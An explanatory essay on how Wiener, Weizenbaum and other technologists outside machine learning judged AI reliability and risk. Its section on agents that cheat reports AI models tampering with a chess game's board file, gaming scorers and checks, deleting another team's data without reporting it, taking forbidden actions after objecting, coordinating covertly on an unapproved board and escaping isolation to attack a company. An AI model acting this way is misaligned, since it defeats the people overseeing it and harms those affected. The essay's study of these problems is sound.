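# How senior technologists outside machine learning shaped early opinion on AI reliability and risk

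## Who the outside commentators were and what they were judging

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting numbers until its behaviour fits data or experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. From 1960 onward, some famous engineers, computer scientists and company founders who worked outside the field gave public opinions on whether anyone could understand such programs, whether people should rely on them, and whether the machines might one day escape human control.

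The outside commentators were best known for work outside AI. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry internet traffic, called himself "only a layman" in *On Neural Networks* before judging neural networks, the kind of learned program behind most current AI. Elon Musk, known for electric cars and rockets, had a far larger audience. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) covers eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets and reports that 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice the share that relied on academics. So people with little training in AI probably reached a wider audience on the subject than almost any individual trained researcher.

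### Who counts as an outsider

An outside technologist is an eminent engineer, computer scientist or technology founder who made their reputation in a field other than machine learning. The definition excludes physicists, such as Stephen Hawking, and philosophers, even if they said a lot about AI.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1960 about machines that learn. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, warned between 1972 and 1980 about programs that nobody understands. David Parnas, a software engineer, criticised missile-defence software and AI in 1985. Peter Neumann, Nancy Leveson and Philip Koopman came to the subject from work on the safety of computer-controlled machinery. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on scientists in 2000 to give up some lines of research. Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft and Steve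 Wozniak of Apple voiced concern about AI around the time of an open letter on it in January 2015. Parnas wrote about AI again in 2017, and Cerf wrote about neural networks in the years up to 2022.

Several of these people are borderline cases as outsiders to machine learning. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. During the war he had worked on predicting an aircraft's path from its past positions, which is not far from learning from data. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a famous early chatbot. Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015, after his first warnings about AI. Parnas had studied under some of AI's founders at Carnegie Mellon University and disliked what they taught, according to *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. They stay on the list because none of them became known for programs trained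 on data, though Wiener in particular could be classed either way.

One can fairly question whether these commentators were qualified to judge AI. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to weigh it. One example is Linus Pauling, the chemist with two Nobel prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer. AI researchers have made the same complaint about their critics. Roger Schank charged in the title of a reply to Hawking that the physicist feared AI without having a clue what it was. The reply is one of many rebuttals in the bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023).

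But Ballantyne also points to "hybridized questions", which nobody can answer well from within a single field. "Is this learned braking system safe enough to sell?" is one. Answering it takes knowledge of machine learning, brakes, software testing and how drivers behave once a machine helps them. A machine-learning researcher who has never certified a car trespasses on it as much as a software engineer who has never trained a network. So it matters which part of the question each commentator had evidence about. Computing was also less settled than some sciences. *Speaking as scientists* compares physicists and computer professionals in the 1980s dispute over missile defence. It finds that the physicists reached a measure of consensus by appealing to natural laws, while the computer professionals stayed divided between theory and practice.

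### Hand-written and learned programs

A car's emergency brake shows the difference between the two kinds of program. An engineer can write the braking program by hand. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes engage and a deceleration a afterwards, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The program reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from a radar and brakes when that distance drops below 35 metres plus a margin. If it brakes too late, someone can find the line of code and see which number was wrong.

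A learned brake starts from examples, say a million camera images that people have labeled "brake" or "do not brake". Each image is stored as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The program multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and sets any negative sums to zero. It repeats this through many layers until it produces a single number, the estimated probability that the car should brake. At first the weights are random and the answers are useless. Training software then compares the answers with the labels, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the total error on the examples, ∇L lists how quickly that error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. After enough steps,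 the brake works on most images.

The programmers wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but no rule for braking, and the finished file contains no line about pedestrians. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read the internal workings of neural networks.

Those attempts have made progress. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* how its researchers first looked at single units inside language models and found that most responded to many unrelated words and concepts. The researchers then used a technique from signal processing to find combinations of units that matched recognisable ideas, more than 30 million of them in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion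 or more. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

Programs that learn are not always hard to understand. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built a box that beat fellow students at a coin-guessing game by remembering their past moves and assuming that the patterns would repeat. The box learned from data, but Parnas points out in his column that anyone who knew what was inside could beat it. Hand-written programs are not always readable either. After many people have patched a large program for years, it can become too hard for any of them to understand. The older commentators mostly dealt with programs of that sort, so it would be a mistake to read their remarks as judgments of modern neural networks.

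### Specification, testing and proof

A system is opaque when nobody, including its builders, can say why it produced a given output. Suppose the learned brake slams on under a bridge on an empty road. The engineers can replay the footage and get the same error every time, yet still not know whether the shadow, the girders or something else triggered it.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time. If a brake fails at a steady rate of once per 100,000 hours of driving, its chance of running 5,000 hours without failing is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. That figure no longer applies if the conditions change, for example from dry summer roads to snow.

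Whether a system is reliable is a separate question from whether anyone can explain how it works. People can tell an "8" from a "B" almost without error but cannot explain how, as early AI researchers discovered when they interviewed readers to copy their rules. A radar with a loose cable is useless even though it is easy to understand. Much of the disagreement in the cases that follow is about whether a good record can make up for the lack of an explanation. Parnas answered flatly in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works."

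A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, which engineers can use to test the program or prove it correct. For the radar brake, it might be "when the measured distance falls below the stopping distance, command full braking within a tenth of a second". For the camera brake, the natural specification is "brake for pedestrians", but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use learning. The marked images substitute for the missing definition, but they are only a sample of cases and don't specify what the brake should do in a case unlike any of them.

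Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A brake that fails once in every million emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of passing three million independent tests in a row, so a maker who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than that needs roughly three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real driving conditions. If the radar brake works correctly at 34 and 36 metres, that is good evidence that it will at 35. Passing a test is much weaker evidence about similar inputs when a program is brittle, as learned programs often are, because it can fail sharply on inputs only slightly different from those it handles well. Cerf mentions pixel changes too small for a person to notice that lead a network to mistake a dog for a cat.

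Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. A few lines of algebra can show that the radar program commands braking at every speed up to 50 metres per second whenever the measured distance is too short. For neural networks of modest size, researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that no change in brightness below a fixed limit alters the answer for one particular image. They cannot prove that the network brakes for pedestrians, because there is no formal statement of that requirement to prove.

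### Three ways of framing the danger

If the learned brake fails to stop for a man carrying a sheet of plywood across the road, explanations of what went wrong will vary a good deal depending on who gives them.

From a software-engineering view, an untrustworthy AI system is a badly specified or untestable program. For example, one company sold a brake without stating what it had to recognise, so no test could have shown that it was ready. The remedy is ordinary discipline, which means writing the specification, relying on radar and physics as much as possible, and using the learned part only where a mistake does no harm, or leaving it out of the car if that is impossible. Parnas (2018) ended the talk *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* with the advice "Fear sloppiness, not power." A blog post at Communications of the ACM makes the same point more bluntly, naming "stuff that does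 not work" as the most menacing risk in AI.

In the system-safety framing, harm comes from the whole system of machine, people and organisation, and engineers manage it with hazard analysis (tracing each possible harm back to its causes) and evidence. The network missed the man with the plywood, but the driver had also stopped watching the road after two years without trouble, managers had made the brake less sensitive when customers complained about false stops, and nobody had collected reports of near misses. Safety engineers would add a second sensor, restrict the roads where the system may operate, and require an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. They can accept an opaque component if the rest of the system catches its failures.

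A brake is too simple to illustrate the loss-of-control framing, in which the fear is that a capable machine may pursue the wrong goal in ways people cannot foresee or stop. A better example would be a program that drives a whole fleet, plans ahead, and was trained with rewards for a low number of recorded collisions. Blocking collision reports would lower that number, and preventing engineers from replacing the program with a more honest one might too. In both cases the program would be doing what its training rewarded, without malfunctioning. The remedies are to get the goal right before switching the machine on, to keep a working means of stopping it, or to hold off building it. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes Musk, who called AI the "biggest existential threat", and Gates, who expected the worry to become real a few decades after machines had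 begun to take over many jobs.

The framings differ most in how they treat an improvement in reliability. Suppose the maker cuts the brake's errors from one in a thousand to one in a million. Parnas warned that programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous, because people come to depend on them. A safety engineer would ask whether drivers now look away so much more that the gain disappears. Someone worried about loss of control would hardly care about the brake, but might see the improvement as another sign of how fast machines are getting better.

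### Telling influence from resemblance

Later researchers and officials said many of the same things as these commentators, but that is weak evidence that the commentators influenced them. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that people working separately have made similar discoveries thousands of times. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has built up and enough investigators are working on the problem. Macaulay and Engels, among many others, had already made the same observation. A more recent data set, which its compiler describes at INSEAD Knowledge, contains 10,927 pairs of candidate "paper twins", scored on measures such as similarity of language and closeness of publication dates. Advice like "test it more" is easier to arrive at than a scientific discovery, since anyone who has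 watched a neural network fail is likely to think of it.

Proving influence with certainty would require showing that the later writer knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it alone. Hardly any case would meet that standard, but weaker tests are workable. The plainest is citation, which counts for more when the later document's argument relies on the earlier work than when it only mentions it. Shared people, such as a student, co-author or committee member who took part in both efforts, are also good evidence. Borrowed wording helps if the phrase is unusual. The order of events can rule influence out but never establish it.

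Funding needs more care as evidence of influence. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for a worldwide programme of research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift plainly had effects, but a grant can explain why a research programme exists without showing where its ideas came from. In *Conceptual Analysis as Thickening*, Wei and Renear imagine a novelist whose views on class produce a bestseller, and whose profits go anonymously to a political theorist, who then has time to work out a theory of class. The novelist's views helped to cause the theory without influencing it.

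In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, published in about 2022, Cerf wondered whether "watcher networks" could signal that another neural network had made a wrong decision. The AI researchers Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) had already proposed, in the same magazine, systems in which one process continually observes another and steps in or raises an alarm, and they pointed to existing research along those lines. A monitor of this kind built today is therefore not necessarily based on Cerf's suggestion. The only transfer of ideas that the column documents is from specialists to Cerf, whose colleagues at Google had told him about a whole subfield devoted to estimating how certain a network is of its output.

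## Norbert Wiener on machines that learn, 1960

Norbert Wiener lectured on automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines able to learn could escape the control of the people who built them, even if they were no cleverer than people. He drew much of his evidence from a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's paper.

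### The argument

Wiener began by completely rejecting the popular belief that a machine cannot be original because nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. People who held this belief concluded that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing. They therefore dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

Wiener answered that some machines already went beyond their designers' limits. IBM's checkers programs learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programs' tactics surprised people, as did the weight they came to give different features of a position.

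Wiener conceded that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually. But a machine that works much faster than its operators, even an unintelligent one, may finish the job long before they understand what it was doing, and by then their criticism is useless. He compared the operators to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

Wiener argued that an off switch is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared operators who cannot keep up with a machine's data to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. In his industrial example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months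 earlier.

The factory in this story works perfectly, but its goal is wrong. Wiener made the same point with a military example, where the stakes are higher. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would let learning machines decide when to launch their missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

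Suppose a war game adds one point for each enemy base destroyed, subtracts one for each base lost, and doesn't count cities. A plan that destroys 40 bases but loses 25 bases and every city at home scores 15, while a ceasefire scores zero. A machine that learns from the score will select the first plan, and more practice will only make it better at finding such plans.

Wiener then joined the two problems in one sentence. If people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere once it has started, he wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Later writers usually quote only the part about purpose. The condition that people cannot interfere matters too, because a badly stated goal does limited harm in a slow machine that they can stop and correct.

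Wiener also made a weaker comparison, between the wish for intelligent, obedient machines and the wish for intelligent, obedient slaves. He said that complete intelligence and complete subservience cannot go together, and supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have ended up running their Roman masters. But a slave, unlike the bottle factory, has wishes of his own, so a critic could easily accuse Wiener of believing in machines with a will.

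### How Samuel's program learned

A player can work out every line of noughts and crosses to the end. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in July 1959, Samuel wrote that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It chose the move that would leave it best off if the opponent always picked the reply with the lowest score.

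The score was a weighted sum of features of the position:

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each feature f compared the two sides in one respect, such as how many moves they had available, and each weight w set how much its feature counted. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the difference in pieces, and the program used 16 of them at a time. The program had to learn how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad.

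The program learned by comparing, after each move, the score it had given the previous position with a new score calculated by looking ahead from the current one. If the score had risen, the features that had counted in the position's favour should get more weight, and if it had fallen, they should get less. The program kept a running correlation for each feature, between −1 and 1, to measure how well the feature's contribution had predicted the direction of the change. A strong correlation gave the feature a large weight, and a negative one reversed the weight's sign.

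A small example with invented numbers shows how this can overturn a programmer's judgment. Let P be the program's lead in pieces, with a fixed weight of 8, and let A measure how much further forward its men stand than the opponent's. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, so a programmer might reasonably think that advancing is good and give A a weight of +2:

S = 8P + 2A

With the pieces level and A = 3, the score is 6. One move later, the program looks ahead and finds that it is going to lose a man while A stays at 3. The score is now −8 + 6 = −2, a drop of 8. Suppose the score falls in this way after eight out of ten positions in which A counted in the program's favour, and rises after the other two. The correlation for A is then (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, and the program reverses the sign of its weight. (Samuel's program would usually change the size of the weight as well, which this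 example ignores.)

S = 8P − 2A

The program has to choose between a bold move that leads to A = 3 and a cautious one that leads to A = 1, with the pieces level in both cases. Under the programmer's weights, the moves score 6 and 2, so the program would make the bold one. Under the learned weights, they score −6 and −2, so it makes the cautious one. The programmer can read the new weight on the printout but not the reason for it, which may be that the advanced pieces left gaps behind them.

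During Samuel's first series of 28 test games, at least 20 features held the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. Samuel took this as evidence that the learning was not yet stable, and a revised version behaved far more steadily. Some of what looked like originality was probably noise. By the end of the first series, people were describing the program as "a better-than-average player", though it had still not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. A second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported great improvement but said that the program still could not outplay masters. Wiener was therefore reasoning about nuclear war from a program of modest ability, although his argument requires only that a program find things its author did not foresee.

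Samuel did not let the program choose whether to count a lead in pieces as good or bad. If it counted a lead as bad, he wrote, it would play "give-away" checkers and get better and better at losing its men. He regarded this setting as one of the instructions that defined the task.

An earlier version of Samuel's program, which only stored positions and their scores, would reach an ending with two kings against one and then fail to finish the game, because nearly every move led to another winning position and scored equally well. Samuel fixed this by slightly lowering the score for each extra move a win would take. He also noted in a footnote that a program adjusted to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones could succeed by counting the squares on the board. That number never changes, so the scores would agree perfectly but the play would be hopeless. Requiring the score to include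 a term for pieces ruled this out. The footnote's example is a small, early case of the problem Wiener was about to describe.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He said that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or lesser ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

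This was almost word for word the belief that Wiener had set out to refute, and the engineer defending it had written the program that supplied the counterexample. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes press coverage that presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler, with IBM's expert arguing against him.

Whether Samuel was right about intentions depends on what counts as putting something into a machine. In the example above, nobody put in the weight of −2, but the programmer put in the rule that produced it, and Samuel's phrase about lesser intentions is broad enough to cover that. Read that broadly, his claim holds for any program, including the one that bankrupts the bottle maker. The owner could use the claim to decide whom to blame, but not to be sure that the factory will stop in time. Apart from the comparison with slaves, Wiener's argument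 does not depend on machines having intentions.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed more about time. Samuel usually limited his program to about 30 seconds a move, and he could restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong, so slow human understanding was only an inconvenience in his laboratory. And if every intention in a machine comes from its programmer in advance, the natural time to check it is before the machine runs. Wiener thought slow understanding was itself the danger, because people may see what is wrong with a goal only when they watch the consequences. Samuel's own paper supports this view. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly allowed for the need to press on towards a win.

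Samuel was no more worried in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a serious attempt to give machines the problems they ought to be solving anyway. Others in the young field had already accepted that they might not understand their programs. Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher on pattern recognition who had studied under Wiener, argued in 1955 that a program able to pick out what was significant might decide well even if its programmer understood the decisions poorly. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of machine learning in the early 1950s, opens with this argument. In 1960, Wiener saw this poor understanding as a reason to be careful about what work to give a machine.

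### Who took up the warning

Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he discussed learning machines alongside questions of religion and ethics, and treated the judging of human purposes as part of the same study as communication and control. The magazine feature *Machines Smarter Than Men?* printed an interview with him alongside the views of other scientists. One of them, Robert Fano of MIT, said that a computer, like a knife, could be a dangerous weapon in irresponsible hands, and that nobody would think of banning knives. Fano was talking about misuse, but the owner in Wiener's bottle factory example misuses nothing, so the remark doesn't address Wiener's argument.

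Joseph Weizenbaum cited Wiener in the 1970s when he warned about programs that nobody understands. Wiener's influence is clearest, however, in the work of Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also helped write the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter. Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, opens with the same sentence and builds a mathematical model of the problem it states. In the model, a person and a robot both do well when the person's goal is met, but only the person knows the goal. The robot has to work it out from what the person does, so nobody has to write the purpose down correctly beforehand, the step Wiener thought would go wrong.

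The same four researchers then asked when such a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose it estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for an owner who knows which case is true and will stop the bad one, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so waiting is better. But if the owner cannot tell the cases apart and in effect decides at random, waiting is worth only half of 4, or 2, and the robot does better by acting at once. The arrangement therefore works only while people understand enough to judge what the machine proposes, so Wiener's point about ataxia still applies under Russell's remedy for the badly stated goal.

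Other parallels are weaker evidence of influence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how strongly the article overlaps with themes the forum had already discussed, which suggests that people reached similar conclusions without having read it. The fables are also weak evidence. Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it, but *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune feature, mentions the same apprentice among several stock images of inventions that turn on their makers.

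### Agents that cheat

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test Wiener's warning on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The behaviour he warned about is usually called reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is close to what Wiener meant by winning on points.

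In one of the experiments, in 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won a game fairly and tampered with the setup in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Samuel and Wiener could each have cited this result for his own side, because the researchers had instructed the models to win and left them no honest way to do it.

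Results on more ordinary tasks are more mixed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst scores, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

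That gap counts against any idea that learning machines are bound to pursue the wrong goal, or that they do so more often as they improve. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not do so more often, and the institute concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. Wiener had expected the danger to grow as machines became more efficient. The tests did not show cheating becoming more frequent with capability, although the institute warns that a capable model's cheating may be harder to detect and do more damage.

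Some of the actions that the institute counted as cheating broke rules that the testers had written down, which fits neither man's account very well. Wiener's machines go wrong because people have described the goal incompletely. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. People give agents like these a purpose twice, first through training rewards and later through task instructions. The two can conflict, so a user who states the goal perfectly may still get the behaviour that training rewarded.

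Catching cheating does not always stop it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% went on to cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Wiener worried that people would notice an error too late to switch the machine off, and in Vaid's experiments, noticing the first cheat was too late if other agents had seen it.

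Wiener's point about speed has held up best. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some of the agents in the test escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person reading one message a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks to read them all. Asking the agents for a summary is a poor substitute, since the models in the British tests did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute has another language model review the records and people check some of the results, but it expects even this to become less effective as models improve.

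## Joseph Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands, 1972 to 1980

In the 1970s Joseph Weizenbaum argued that governments and companies already depended on programs nobody could understand. These were large hand-written programs that many people had patched over the years, not the learning machines that worried Wiener. Weizenbaum thought that nobody could properly challenge the output of such a program, and that nobody was responsible for it.

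### The author of ELIZA

Weizenbaum came to the United States in the mid-1930s, after his family fled Nazi Germany. According to MIT News, he joined a General Electric team in 1955 that built the first computer system dedicated to banking, and later wrote SLIP, a set of tools for programs that handle lists of symbols. The banking system's customer was the Bank of America, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum*. So he had worked on the kind of large, practical software he later criticised.

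His best-known program, ELIZA, appeared in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and turning their own words into questions. It didn't understand those words, but some people treated it as a sympathetic listener. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a tool for studying how people interpret a machine's output, not as a chatbot. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that people increasingly based important decisions on computer output, and that the person ultimately responsible for interpreting "what the machine says" had to judge whether to believe it, much like someone talking to ELIZA.

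Six years later he no longer thought there was such a person. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote, "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'".

### Theories and patchworks

In the article, Weizenbaum praised two programs based on explicit theories. Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and Mathlab did algebra and calculus. He wrote that a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer is disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics, not with the machine or its programmer, unless the program has a bug.

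Suppose such a program returns x sin x + cos x as the integral of x cos x. The user can differentiate the answer, which gives sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x, so the answer is right. If the program had returned x sin x − cos x, differentiating it would give x cos x + 2 sin x, and any calculus student could show the error.

Weizenbaum contrasted these programs with "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" strung together until they worked. His examples were the programs that selected bombing targets in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon. An officer who doubted a target had no theory to consult, because the answer came from a mass of rules that different people had added for different reasons. As a result, he argued, organisations made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could change the rules because any substantial change was likely to stop the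 system working. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He wrote that the Pentagon's systems had no authors in that sense.

Weizenbaum's evidence for all this was thin. He gave no details of the military programs and cited no source on how they were written. He had a better example in the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but too many people depended on to replace. He also described a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in September 1971, but a program that everyone understands can contain such an error too. He credited Wiener's 1960 article with foretelling the problem, but Wiener had been writing about people who understand a machine too late, whereas the understanding of a patchwork program may be lost for good.

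### How a patchwork grows

An invented example shows how a program can get into this state. In 1965 a programmer at a bank writes a rule that charges a fee on any loan payment more than ten days late. Two years later overseas customers complain because their post is slow, and a second programmer stops the fee by entering their due date as day 99. In 1969 a third programmer, who has never met the other two, notices that no month has a day 99 and uses it to mark loans the bank has given up on. That month the program writes off the loan of every overseas customer. Someone adds an exception the same evening, and the program works again.

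Each of these changes made sense to the person who made it. But removing any one of them may now break another, and the people who knew why have left. With 20 such exceptions, each of which may or may not apply to a given loan, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations, and nobody is going to test them all.

Weizenbaum blamed staff turnover above all. Big systems take years to build, and most of the original programmers have moved on by the time anyone uses them. His student Ronni Rosenberg gave a fuller account in her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). She wrote that managers divided the work into small routine jobs, so many programmers never learned what the whole system was for. Deadlines led programmers to prefer quick fixes to reorganisation, and they found it more fun to find a bug than to tidy up afterwards. The team that maintained a system was in practice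 a different group of people from the team that had designed it, even if it had the same name. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), Weizenbaum described the lone programmer as "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver", a position nobody holds in a program written by 50 people.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI and Weizenbaum's colleague at MIT, wrote in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967) that when a program grows by partly understood patches, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Weizenbaum quoted the remark in his book. He and AI's leaders therefore agreed that such programs existed, but disagreed about what followed from that.

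### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

A month after the *Science* article appeared, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Nine came from computing research and industry, and the tenth was a director of the Bank of Scotland. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, had included Weizenbaum's article among the papers for the meeting. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, said it was "too early to speculate". The whole group signed a conclusion in which they agreed that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they proposed no action.

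Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, uses archives to show how much the group speculated anyway. On the first and last days, Michie used a questionnaire to ask when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a serious risk of a "take-over". One participant's notes list possible dangers, including political megalomaniacs, cut-throat international competition and "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". The group's answer to the last danger, which was Weizenbaum's subject, was more research, on programs that could understand other programs.

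Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early. Michie knew that a government review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to turn British funding away from Michie's kind of work. In his early letters, Michie had planned a meeting about threats and researchers' responsibility, but when it took place, the title referred only to "implications" and the agenda included benefits. The evidence about Michie's motives is circumstantial. McCarthy seems to have had a different reason, since he expected AI itself to help people compare policies.

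Whatever the motives, "too early" was a poor answer to Weizenbaum, because the programs he complained about were already choosing targets. The group was thinking about machines as clever as people, which did not exist. "Too early" was a better answer on AI itself, because researchers later largely gave up the group's methods in favour of neural networks, and detailed rules written in 1972 would probably have dealt with the wrong technology.

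### The reviews of 1976

Weizenbaum developed the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which also attacked AI researchers as an "artificial intelligentsia". *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on the book, sums up its conclusion that computers should not decide law cases, give psychotherapy or plan battles, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible.

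McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy*, going through the five claims that McCarthy had taken to be the book's main points. These included the claims that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, that there are tasks they should not do, and that science is not the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum said he had put no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, and had argued only that its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some matters because it would learn from a different experience of the world. Neither the five points nor Weizenbaum's reply mentions programs that nobody understands.

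Some of McCarthy's objections were about Weizenbaum himself. McCarthy repeatedly traced the book to "new left" politics and suggested that quarrels over jobs at MIT lay behind it, but neither would make its arguments false. His objection about psychotherapy was stronger. He asked what could be wrong with treatment by a machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as objects. But he offered the claim about patients as a belief, without evidence from any, and a study could test it.

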